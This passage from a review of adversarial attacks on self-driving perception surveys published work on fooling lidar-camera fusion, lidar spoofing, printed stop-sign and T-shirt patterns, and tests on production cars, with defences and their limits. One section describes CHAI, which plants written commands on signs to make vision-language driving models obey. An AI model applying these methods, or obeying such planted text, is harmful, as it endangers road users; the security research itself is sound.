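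This attack fools only cameras, so a lidar could expose it by measuring the distance directly. A third camera at a different spacing could also help, because the wrong match would usually give a different distance for each pair of cameras. Still, the result shows why two cameras don't amount to two independent measurements. Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker, which gives engineers another reason to fix it. Rampazzi's group changed the conventional software to recognize repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and also modified the neural networks. They tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle.

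### What still favours the defender

The secrecy of robotaxi software probably offers the most protection. The attacks by Cao, Tu and Zhu and their colleagues were all white-box. Cao and colleagues report that objects designed for one pair of detectors fooled another pair about 75% of the time, but most of the pairs they compared had one detector in common. The rooftop object transferred much less well. Versions designed on one dataset hid only 13% to 14% of vehicles in the other, which involved different sensors and a detector trained on different data.

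The need for special equipment rules out only some of these attacks. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a 2025 paper on printed road posters, argues that altering lidar data usually takes complex equipment such as laser diodes or industrial 3D printers. This is true of a full-size printed cone, but attackers can also use cardboard and foil. People may not notice the objects either. In a survey, 105 people judged the altered cone about as innocent as an ordinary one. Drones hovering behind a car are more conspicuous, though at 20 mph Zhu and colleagues needed them in place for only 2.8 seconds.

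Hiding objects from lidar also has a physical limit. The altered cone, the cardboard boards and most of the car behind them still reflect laser pulses, so the lidar still records points that the detectors fail to recognize. Software that braked for any solid cluster in its path, identified or not, would be harder to fool, but it would probably also brake more often for harmless things such as spray or steam. Zhu and colleagues counted only whether the system detected the target car, so their success rate doesn't show whether such a check would have stopped the Lincoln.

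None of these attacks has been shown to work on a commercial robotaxi. The physical tests used open-source detectors and at most one sensor of each kind, whereas Waymo's robotaxis carry several of each. Cao and colleagues suggest that extra sensors in different positions might make an adversarial object harder to design, because it would have to work from several viewpoints at once, but they didn't test this.

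How much retraining helps varies widely. Tu and colleagues trained their network on attacked examples and added a step that filters noise from the image features. This cut the share of hidden vehicles in XENITH from 43.2% to 3.6% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, although false vehicles still appeared in 7.5% of attempts. Retraining YOLOv3 on altered benches lowered MSF-ADV's success rate only to 69%, and Zhu and colleagues' boards still succeeded 50% of the time against their own defence. Attackers who know about a defence can design attacks to get around it, so these defences may be less effective than the figures suggest.

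Newer fusion networks also appear vulnerable. Cao and colleagues tested only rule-based fusion, but Zhu and colleagues also simulated their boards against BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar features in a top-down view. BEVFusion's detection rate fell from 100% to 8%, and that of a network using all three sensors fell to 10%. Cui and colleagues have since extended the approach to fusion across both sensors and past frames.

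Research on defences still often leaves out coordinated attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, tests attacks on the camera and on the radar but explicitly excludes attacks on both at once.

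## Attacks through one sensor that mislead the combined result

The dented cone and the foil-covered boards had to disturb every sensor that could have found the object. Disturbing only one sensor is much easier. Such an attack should fail if accurate data from the other sensors outweigh the false data, which often happens when the attacker ignores those sensors. Attacks designed to mislead the fusion step are more successful, even through the sensor that contributes less to the result.

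### How much a second sensor helps

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) on four versions of the detector YOLOv4. One used only camera images, one used only lidar distances, and two used both. One of the fused versions joined the data at the input, and the other joined features from separate camera and lidar branches. They scored each version by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones.

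On 202 unaltered frames from Waymo's public driving recordings, the fused versions scored 0.361 and 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. When the researchers altered either the image or the lidar points, the fused versions usually scored higher than the version that used only the attacked sensor. Joining the data at the input helped most when the attack could change every pixel.

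The usual way to harden a detector is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to its training data, but this can make a fusion detector less robust. When Wang and colleagues trained the early-fusion version on attacked images, its score on ordinary data fell from 0.361 to 0.200, and it became less robust to all but the strongest image attacks. It also became much more vulnerable to attacks on the lidar, perhaps because it had learned to rely less on its camera and more on its lidar. Training on attacks against both sensors together avoided some of these problems but improved robustness only slightly.

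There is similar evidence for lidar spoofing. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues simulated an older attack that adds a cluster of false points without regard to the camera image. It often made lidar-only detectors report a nonexistent car a few metres ahead, but three of the four fusion networks tested generally reported it less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNet, was unreliable even without an attack, when nearly 40% of its detections were false.

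### Why accurate data may not correct false data

Most fusion networks have no separate step in which one sensor checks another. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, explain the consequence with a simplified network layer. It combines camera features $a_j$ and lidar features $b_j$ into fused features:

$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \sum_j w'_{ij}\,b_j$$

If an attack changes the first camera feature by $\Delta$, each fused feature becomes

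$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i1}\,\Delta$$

The lidar terms are still there, but they don't cancel the error. Later layers could in principle learn to cancel it, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce this because the training data contain no attacks.

An attack on one sensor can succeed even if the network gives that sensor a small weight. Suppose a network scores a possible car as $0.2a + 0.8b$, where $a$ is the camera's evidence and $b$ is the lidar's, and accepts scores above 0.5. A clear view of a car gives 1 for both, so the score is 1. If dirt covers the lens and $a$ falls to 0, the score is still 0.8 and the network detects the car. But if an attacker finds a pattern that pushes $a$ to −2, the score falls to 0.4 and the network misses the car. A test with a dirty lens would therefore underestimate the risk from an attack.

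*Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that altering the camera image alone can mislead AVOD, a fusion network that seems to rely mainly on lidar. The researchers paired the camera images from 600 scenes with the lidar data from the same scenes in every combination, so the two sensors usually recorded different places. AVOD still correctly located 91% of the objects in the lidar data, even though most of the images were unrelated. But when the researchers deliberately altered the images to mislead AVOD, they hid 94% of the vehicles it had previously detected.

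Creating false vehicles through the camera was harder: it still worked 89% of the time, but it needed pixel changes more than four times as large. The researchers allowed false vehicles only where the lidar had recorded some points, so a simple rule that rejects objects in empty space wouldn't have stopped the attack.

These were digital, white-box attacks that calculated a new alteration for each image. A single patch for all vehicles hid 64% of them, while patches of random noise hid none. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the image-specific hiding attack from 94% to 63%. A redesigned fusion layer reduced the creation attack's success rate from 89% to 39%, but the hiding attack still worked 80% of the time. Both defences also made AVOD less accurate on ordinary data.

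In some designs, an object that one sensor misses cannot be detected by the whole system. Frustum PointNet, for example, uses lidar points only from the directions where a camera detector has found something. If the camera detector misses a car, the network never processes the car's lidar points. Park and colleagues left out designs of this kind because any attack that fools the camera detector also fools the whole system.

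Late fusion avoids this mixing of features, but it can still give more weight to the attacked sensor. According to Cheng and colleagues, Apollo weights lidar detections more heavily than camera detections, which would make it harder to attack through the camera and easier to attack through the lidar.

### Printed patches against camera-lidar networks

Cheng and colleagues tested camera-only attacks on six newer fusion networks, using the public driving dataset nuScenes. They added two kinds of patch to the recorded images and left the lidar data unchanged. One patch, 2 m by 2.5 m, lay on the road and was meant to hide everything near it. The other, a 1 m square on the back of a car, was meant to hide only that car.

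| Network | mAP without patch | mAP with road patch | Target car's score without patch | Target car's score with patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
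| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The paper's most striking result, the fall from 0.824 to 0.353, comes from one network in one scene, where the car was waiting at a traffic light. The road patch had almost no effect on four of the six fusion networks. The patch on the car is stronger evidence against fusion, because it pushed the car's average score below the detection threshold of 0.3 in all six networks, even though the lidar still recorded the car accurately in every frame.

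The result for BEVFusion-PKU also shows that an attack through one sensor can do far more damage than the sensor's normal contribution would suggest. On the standard nuScenes benchmark, the network scores 0.649 with lidar alone and 0.679 with the camera added, a gain of only 0.03. Yet the road patch more than halved the network's score in the test scene.

Cheng and colleagues traced the difference between networks partly to how they process images. The two BEVFusion networks use a transformer that relates distant parts of an image, so a patch on the road can affect the detection of a pedestrian several metres away. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with an older convolutional network, which looks mainly at small neighbourhoods of pixels, the vulnerable areas shrank towards the objects. This change would help against road patches but probably not against a patch on the car.

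Distance limited both attacks. In a separate test on BEVFusion-PKU, a road patch of 3 m by 5 m reduced the score by 59% to 71% when it was 7 m to 9 m away, but by less than 1% at 10 m. With hard braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within 9 m from about 23 mph, so the road patch mainly threatens slow cars and cars about to pull away. The 1 m patch on a vehicle still worked at 15 m, the longest distance tested, and cut the vehicle's score from 0.655 to 0.146. A patch half as wide and half as high had almost no effect at that distance. A car travelling at 35 mph needs 20 m to stop, and even the larger patch has not been tested that far away.

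The physical test combined new photographs with recorded lidar data. The researchers printed the road patch, photographed three people standing near it and substituted the photographs for the camera images in 30 recorded frames, placing the people where pedestrians had stood in the recording. The average pedestrian score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the patch still worked after being printed and photographed, but no car drove towards it with both sensors running.

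### Attacks through lidar and radar

An attacker can also add points to the lidar data without touching the camera data. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that hides a car from a fusion network called MVX-Net by placing false points above the car's roof. Adding 20 points hid 39 of 100 cars in KITTI recordings, and adding 200 hid 99.

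This failure occurred even though both sensors still provided good evidence of the car. The image was unaltered, and all the lidar points on the car's body remained. Distant cars were easier to hide because they return fewer lidar points of their own.

Producing those points on a road would be difficult. Yang and colleagues allowed at most one point per laser ray, only at angles where the lidar fires, and kept all the points within a 10° arc. But they used full knowledge of MVX-Net to calculate the exact points for each scene, and never fired a laser at a sensor.

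Camera-radar fusion appears to rely less evenly on its sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested two object detectors and three distance estimators. Camera blur, which an attacker might cause by disturbing the camera's stabilizer with sound, seriously degraded results even though the radar data stayed accurate. At the weakest setting of vertical blur, the object detector RADIANT lost about 20% of its mAP, and the average error of one distance estimator more than tripled.

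Corrupting the radar had much less effect. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered RADIANT's mAP only from 0.380 to 0.370, and that of the other detector, CRN, from 0.575 to 0.559. In these object detectors, the camera usually proposes the objects and the network keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. False radar points therefore do little harm, but the radar can also do little to reveal a vehicle that the camera has missed, so these small drops are not evidence that the radar protects the car.

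The radar attacks were also fairly crude. The researchers added, removed or shifted points by set percentages and didn't search for the changes that would do the most damage. The tests on AVOD showed that a network can tolerate crude sensor errors and still be vulnerable to designed ones.

### The frustum attack

The older spoofing attack failed against most fusion networks because the camera had no car where the lidar reported one. Hallyburton and colleagues removed this disagreement by placing the false points in line with a real car. Their method works because a single camera measures direction much better than distance. A point $X$ metres to the side, $Y$ metres up and $Z$ metres ahead appears in the image at

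$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ gives the same position in the image. A box around a car in the image therefore corresponds to a long pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance. The part of this pyramid that contains the scene is called a frustum. False lidar points anywhere inside it still land in the car's box when the software projects them onto the image.

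Checking the car's apparent size against its measured distance provides limited protection. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide and 25 m away is 72 pixels wide in the image. If false points make it appear 32 m away, those 72 pixels correspond to a width of 2.3 m, which is plausible for a van or lorry. The check would catch a shift to 55 m, because the vehicle would have to be 4 m wide.

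The attack is black-box and requires only the approximate position of a real vehicle. In one example, a car 25 m away returned 238 genuine lidar points, and the researchers added 20 false points about 7 m behind it. Frustum PointNet allows only one object per camera box, so it detected the car at the false position instead of the real one, which makes this a displacement attack. In networks without that limit, the false points can create an additional vehicle and sometimes also make the real one disappear.

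Hallyburton and colleagues tested eight systems. Three used only lidar (PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR), four were fusion networks (Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet, AVOD and EPNet), and the eighth was Apollo. They simulated more than 75 million attacks on the first seven using KITTI recordings, placing 2 to 200 false points from 10 m in front of the target vehicle to 30 m behind it. For nearly every target 15 m to 40 m away, at least one combination of point count and placement created a false vehicle. At 35 m, at least one combination hid about half of the real vehicles from every network except EPNet.

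These figures describe how many vehicles were vulnerable to some version of the attack, so they overstate how often a single attempt would work. An attacker on the road wouldn't know in advance which version would work best. But the false points didn't have to form a precise shape, because randomly scattered points did about as well as points copied from a real car. Fewer than 20 were usually enough when the attacker chose the best distance.

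The attack also worked across frames. In a simulated motorway scene, five successive sets of false points over one second moved steadily away from the self-driving car. The tracker estimated that the car ahead was speeding up, which could lead adaptive cruise control to accelerate towards it. Each step was small enough to pass the tracker's statistical test for rejecting implausible measurements. In a separate test on recorded simulator data, false points in front of a real car caused Apollo to brake hard.

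### Checks for physical consistency

Real objects block laser pulses, so defenders have tried to identify false objects by looking for violations of this rule. Hallyburton and colleagues tested three such defences against the frustum attack.

| Defence | What it checks | Successful attacks that it failed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Whether laser pulses seem to pass through the object | 92–100% |
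| SVF | Whether the points look like an object from the lidar's viewpoint | 90% |
| ShadowCatcher | Whether the object casts a normal shadow in the lidar data | 58–91% on fusion networks |

The attack gets past CARLO because a real car already blocks most of the pulses that would otherwise travel through the space behind it, so a false car there breaks few physical rules. ShadowCatcher caught more of the attacks, but it also rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects that the fusion networks detected, so a car couldn't use it in this form. The researchers had to rebuild all three defences because the original code wasn't available, and the originals may perform better.

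An attacker can also exploit CARLO. If false points appear behind a real car, CARLO may classify the car as fake because pulses seem to be passing through it. With 200 false points, this hid real vehicles 50 m away in more than 40% of attempts.

A fourth defence, LIFE, compares the camera with the lidar directly. Hallyburton and colleagues didn't test it but argued that it would miss the frustum attack. Two of its three checks compare the sensors in the flat image, where the false points agree with the camera. The third measures distance with a pair of cameras, but at too few points to cover the whole scene. LIFE's developers had already reported that it struggled with false objects very near or behind real ones.

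Cross-sensor checks may still work, but they need to compare the quantity that the attacker has changed. The frustum attack changes the measured distance, so the best check would be another measurement of distance, such as a radar echo or a denser comparison of two camera images. If radar still placed the car at 25 m while lidar placed it at 32 m, the software could detect the conflict, but none of the fusion networks in the study used radar.

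Detecting a conflict doesn't reveal which sensor is wrong, and Cheng and colleagues regard this as an open problem. The planner may not need this information, because it can brake for the nearer position, but that makes it easier for an attacker to cause a needless stop. A consistency check doesn't help against hiding attacks if it runs only on objects that the fusion network has already detected, so it has to start from each sensor's own evidence.

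### Spoofing newer lidars and moving cars

Hallyburton and colleagues' physical experiment was much more limited than their simulations. They used a VLP-16, an older lidar that fires in a predictable pattern, and aimed a laser at it over the roof of a parked car. They could move the false points towards or away from the sensor at will. They repeated the test with the target car moving, but the lidar and the laser stayed still. In a real attack, the victim's car would normally be moving, so the attacker would have to keep the laser aimed at its lidar.

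In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues addressed the first limitation by testing nine lidars from older and newer generations. Some newer models vary the time between pulses at random. An attacker who can't predict a pulse can't choose where a false point will appear. This is a serious obstacle for the frustum attack, which depends on controlling distance. Other models give their pulses a recognizable pattern, or fingerprint, and reject echoes without it.

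These features protect less well against attacks that hide an object. The attacker doesn't need to place points accurately and can fire pulses so rapidly that they displace the genuine echoes. Sato and colleagues found that this worked on some newer lidars that resisted false points, though fingerprinting made it much harder.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported a test on moving cars. Their equipment found the lidar on an approaching vehicle and kept a laser aimed at it. They attacked from as far away as 110 m. With a car driving at 60 km/h (37 mph), they removed objects from its lidar data with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was about 20 m away, roughly the distance it needed to stop. They also adapted the attack to lidars with fingerprinting, using some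 knowledge of the sensor's scan timing.

The older objection that nobody could aim at a moving car is therefore much weaker, at least for attackers with specialized equipment. But removing an object's lidar points doesn't remove it from the camera image or the radar data. Whether the car still brakes depends on whether its software can act on those sensors when the lidar doesn't detect the object. A robotaxi may also carry several lidars that the attacker would have to hit.

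### Signs, signals and text

Some information is available from only one sensor. Lidar can confirm that a road sign is a flat panel on a pole, but not what the sign tells drivers to do, so a false sign made from sheet metal would pass that check. The same problem affects traffic lights and the gestures or handwritten boards people use at roadworks. A map can help with permanent signs.

This matters more as developers experiment with vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. Such a model can read an unfamiliar sign and reason about it, but it may also follow instructions it should ignore. *CHAI* (2026) describes an attack that puts written commands in a scene, for instance on a sign. It searches for the wording and appearance most likely to make the model obey. The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time on DriveLM, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about driving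 scenes and what the car should do.

That figure is weak evidence of how often a robotaxi would obey a malicious sign, because DriveLM tests a model's answers to questions about camera images without using those answers to control a car. A complete driving system would also have a map and a planner that checks for obstacles. If a sign directed the car through a crossing full of pedestrians, the lidar would still detect them, and the planner could reject the instruction. Lidar would be much less useful against a sign that directed the car to stop on an empty road or take the wrong turning, because neither action would bring it near an obstacle.

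## Whether a perception error changes what the car does

Most of the success rates so far count frames or scenes in which a detector failed. Cao and colleagues also simulated whole drives, and their dented cone caused a collision every time, but few attacks have been tested this way. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University ran such simulations for the best-known stop-sign attacks. They report in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that signs which fooled a detector in up to 71.2% of frames never made the simulated car run a stop sign.

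### Stop signs in a simulated car

The researchers printed five altered signs at full size. One copied Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, two came from a 2019 attack by Yue Zhao and colleagues, and two used the method from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) by Jia, Lu and colleagues. (These are not the Jia and Lu who introduced tracker hijacking.) Each sign targeted a particular detector.

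The sign stood at the roadside, as it would at a real junction, and the researchers filmed it along the car's direction of travel, from 45 m to 4 m away. Earlier tests had often moved the camera straight towards the sign. The researchers split the approach into nine distance ranges, ran the target detector on at least 400 frames from each, and recorded how often it found the sign.

They then used those detection rates in a driving simulator. The simulator supplied a correct stop-sign detection in each frame, and the software deleted it at random, with a probability equal to the miss rate at that distance. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The test was closed-loop, so braking affected which detection rate applied next. They made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, with different starting positions, and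 counted a violation whenever the car passed the stop line.

The component-level success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but the system-level rate was zero for all five signs. The highest component-level rate, for the stickers against YOLOv2, looks less impressive when broken down by distance.

| Distance | Unaltered sign found by YOLOv2 | Sign with stickers found by YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
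| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is the plain average of the miss rates in the nine ranges. Five of those ranges lie beyond 20 m, where YOLOv2 couldn't detect an ordinary sign either, and they account for more than three quarters of the total. Between 10 m and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The stickers helped the attacker only within 10 m, and a car braking hard from 25 mph needs about 10 m to stop.

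The other signs impaired their detectors at longer range, but the effect faded before the car had to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop. Between 15 m and 20 m, YOLOv3 detected Zhao and colleagues' sign in 90.4% of frames, compared with 100% for an ordinary sign. The tracker had therefore accepted the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, and the car stopped in time.

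Ten runs per setting is a small sample. An attack that caused a violation in one in five drives would have about an 11% chance of causing none in ten. But the detection rates explain the result well enough that luck is unlikely to account for all of it.

### Designing for the distances that matter

The researchers attributed the zero to how the patterns had been calculated, and didn't conclude that stop-sign attacks are harmless. They proposed two changes, which they call SysAdv, to which views of the sign the attacker averages over.

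One change corrects the mix of sign sizes. Earlier attacks drew sizes uniformly from some range of pixel widths, but an approaching camera records far more small signs than large ones. If the sign has a real width $L$ and the camera a focal length $f$ in pixels, the sign's width in the image at distance $D$ is $s = fL/D$. A car that starts at distance $D_0$ and drives at a constant speed $v$, recording $\eta$ frames a second, has recorded

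$$F = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{fL}{s}\right)$$

frames by the time the sign has grown to $s$ pixels. The number of frames near any given size is the derivative of this:

$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v\,s^2}$$

The attacker should therefore sample a sign of size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/s^2$. When sizes run from 30 to 416 pixels, as in one of the researchers' tests, uniform sampling makes 82% of the sampled signs more than 100 pixels wide, but the sign is that wide in only about 25% of the frames in a real approach.

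SysAdv's other change is to design the pattern only for distances where hiding the sign can affect the outcome. Once the car is closer than its minimum braking distance, detecting the sign no longer helps it stop before the line. At the longest distances, the detector would miss the sign anyway, so the attacker gains nothing by hiding it.

Designing a pattern for a narrower range of sign sizes helps because a single pattern has limited room to cover many sizes. In a purely simulated test against YOLOv2, a pattern designed for sizes from 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign in 98.6% of frames between 4 m and 5 m, when the car was about to pass it. Its success rate was only 0% to 6% between 5 m and 20 m. A pattern designed for 30 to 100 pixels did poorly between 4 m and 5 m but hid the sign in 81.1% of frames between 15 m and 20 m.

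The researchers printed new signs with both changes, filmed them the same way and repeated the simulated drives. They compared the results only at speeds where the car had always stopped for an unaltered sign, which excluded the higher speeds for the older detectors.

| Detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
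| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. Changing only the mix of sizes would have raised it by 20 points, and changing only the range would have raised it by 28. The average component-level success rate for the same three detectors rose by only about 18 points, from 55% to 73%, so that figure alone greatly understates the improvement.

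### Why the faster car ran the sign

The YOLOv5 results depend heavily on where the pattern works. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv5 missed each printed sign. The last column covers a smoother version of the SysAdv pattern, which the researchers made for the 25 mph test.

| Distance | Original attack | SysAdv | Smoother SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
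| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% | 97.7% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% | 66.1% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% | 26.3% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 4.3% | 42.1% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 51.7% |

At 35 mph the car needs 20 m to stop. The original pattern loses its effect between 30 m and 20 m, so the tracker has time to accept the sign. With SysAdv, the detector finds the sign in only 6.6% of frames even in the last 5 m before the car must start braking. If detections are independent, the chance of detecting the sign in four given consecutive frames, which satisfies a hit count of 4, is about 60% with the original pattern and about 0.002% with SysAdv. The tracker therefore almost never passes the sign to the planner in time, and the car crossed the line in all ten runs.

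At 25 mph the car can wait until it is about 10 m away. The pattern now also has to work between 10 m and 15 m, where YOLOv5 found the SysAdv sign in more than 95% of frames, and the car stopped every time. The smoother pattern penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It worked much better at close range but worse between 15 m and 30 m, and it produced one violation in ten runs. (That run is the 10% in the table of violations.)

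The attacks therefore work better at higher speeds in these tests, because a faster car has to detect the sign from further away, where the sign looks small and its image is easier to corrupt. A car that approaches junctions slowly gets a clear view of the sign while it can still stop.

The violation rate also counts very different outcomes as the same failure. At 35 mph, the car would have detected the SysAdv sign reliably from about 15 m. If it then braked at 6 m/s², it would still cross the line at about 18 mph, but that is much less dangerous than crossing at 35 mph.

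### Different trackers, gentler brakes and pedestrians

The researchers repeated the 35 mph test on YOLOv5 with three tracker settings: Apollo's, Autoware.AI's and one from a research paper with a much higher reserved age (H = 4, R = 40). They tested each with hard braking (6 m/s²) and gentler braking (3.4 m/s²). SysAdv caused violations in 98% of runs on average, and the original attack in 18%. With hard braking, raising R to 40 did not protect the car from SysAdv, which makes sense if the tracker never accepts the sign.

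The finding that older attacks have no system-level effect holds only for a car that will brake hard when it detects a sign late. With hard braking, the original attack never caused a violation at any tracker setting. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker and 50% with Autoware.AI's. At that rate, the car needs 36 m to stop from 35 mph, and the original pattern was already hiding the sign at that distance.

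It holds even less well for pedestrians. The researchers tested a pattern that Kaidi Xu and others had printed on T-shirts to make a detector miss the wearer. They added the pattern digitally to recorded video, used the resulting detection rates in the simulator and counted collisions.

| Detector | Speed | Collisions, original pattern | Collisions, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 20% | 50% |
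| YOLOv2 | 30 mph | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv2 | 35 mph | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 50% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 50% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 35 mph | 80% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 10% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 60% | 90% |

SysAdv raised the average collision rate from 47% to 82%. But the original pattern reached 47% even though it was designed without considering braking distances or trackers, so an attacker doesn't always need a model of the whole car to change how it drives.

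### What the simulation leaves out

These results describe a simulated car that relies on a camera to find the sign. Lidar could have detected the pedestrian in the patterned T-shirt. The researchers suggest checking camera detections against lidar as a possible defence, but note that this isn't a fundamental solution. For a stop sign, checking against a map would be more useful. All the attacks were also white-box.

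The simulator also used the detection rates to decide independently for each frame whether the sign was detected. Real misses tend to come in runs, and an attack needs a run of misses to delete an existing track, so the original attacks might do somewhat better on a real road than in simulation. SysAdv's results at 35 mph depend less on this assumption, because the detector missed the sign in nearly every frame that mattered.

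The car's movement also affected only the distance. It didn't blur the image, change the light or shift the camera's view of the sign as the car braked. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) announced early results in *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* and planned tests on a vehicle-sized research platform, but the 2023 tests were run only in simulation. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites the 2023 finding as a central reason for running closed-loop tests on hardware.

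### Tests on production cars

Researchers usually can't inspect the software in a production car, but they can test it with printed signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims to present the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers made the signs without access to the car's model and report that the signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions.

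Jia and colleagues tried their own signs on an unnamed new 2021 car. Its system read only speed limits and displayed each limit after the car had passed the sign. They altered a 40 km/h sign once to hide it from the system and once to make the system misread it. In both cases, the display failed to show the correct limit. Their hiding pattern had also fooled YOLOv5 in 96.5% of frames in a separate driving test at 20 to 30 km/h. Together, the results seem to suggest that a strong attack on a public detector might carry over to commercial systems.

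A larger test gave a much less alarming result. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), from the group behind SysAdv, tested four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024, chosen from five popular models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson). They didn't reveal which result belonged to which car. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limit signs.

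They recreated three hiding attacks, by Eykholt, Zhao, Jia and their respective colleagues, and used two public detectors to calculate patterns for each. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and type of sign. Each car drove past each sign three times on a rooftop car park. An attack counted as successful if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. The other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the 51.6% average the original papers reported for transfer to other detectors. Jia and colleagues' attack, which had fooled the unnamed car from 2021, failed against all four.

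The two successes are still serious. Eykholt and colleagues' attack had transferred to other detectors less than 20% of the time in its original tests, but it worked against this production system in all three runs. A manufacturer can't assume its system is safer than a public detector just because the attacker hasn't seen it.

The test's limits could bias its results in either direction. The cars drove at 5 mph, so their cameras captured many more frames of the sign than they would at normal speed. The researchers also had to recreate the attacks without the original code, although their versions of Eykholt's and Jia's attacks closely matched the published success rates. They checked what the car displayed, not whether it slowed down. The McAfee test with a strip of tape also included the cruise control.

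### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that something other than the detector was helping the cars. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Those that read speed limits, for example, displayed the limit as they passed the spot.

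An ordinary tracker would have deleted the sign within about three seconds. These cars stored the sign's type and position until they had driven past it, however long that took. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

Sign memory makes hiding harder, because a single clear view before the car reaches the sign can be enough. It makes creation easier for the same reason, since a false sign only has to fool the car once. Suppose that the approach consists of several stretches, each long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and that the attack works in stretch $j$ with probability $x_j$, independently of the others. The chances that it works on the whole system are

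$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_j x_j, \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1 - \prod_j (1 - x_j)$$

With five stretches and a 50% chance in each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and creation 97%.

The researchers used a version of these formulas, with new outdoor measurements at up to 30 m, to re-evaluate published attacks. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack fooled its target detector in 87.1% of frames, but its estimated success rate against a system with sign memory was 45.1%. Their creation attack fooled the detector in about a third as many frames, yet its estimated system-level success rate was 87.6%. Against six other detectors, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for creation. The estimates for Eykholt's and Jia's hiding attacks were 6.6% and 5.2%, even when the attacker knew the detector.

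These results come from formulas rather than road tests. The formulas treat the share of fooled frames in a stretch as the probability that the attack succeeds throughout it, and nobody outside the manufacturers knows how many detections it takes to store a sign. If a system stored a sign after one detected frame, hiding a real sign would be harder than the formulas suggest, and creating a fake one would be easier. A system that waited for many matching frames would behave more like a tracker that requires a high hit count.

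Memory also can't explain every failed attack on production cars. The one car without sign memory resisted every hiding attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The attacks on the car without memory more likely failed because their patterns were calculated on public detectors and didn't transfer to its software. Maps can't have helped any of the cars, because no map would include a sign that researchers had just placed on a car park roof.

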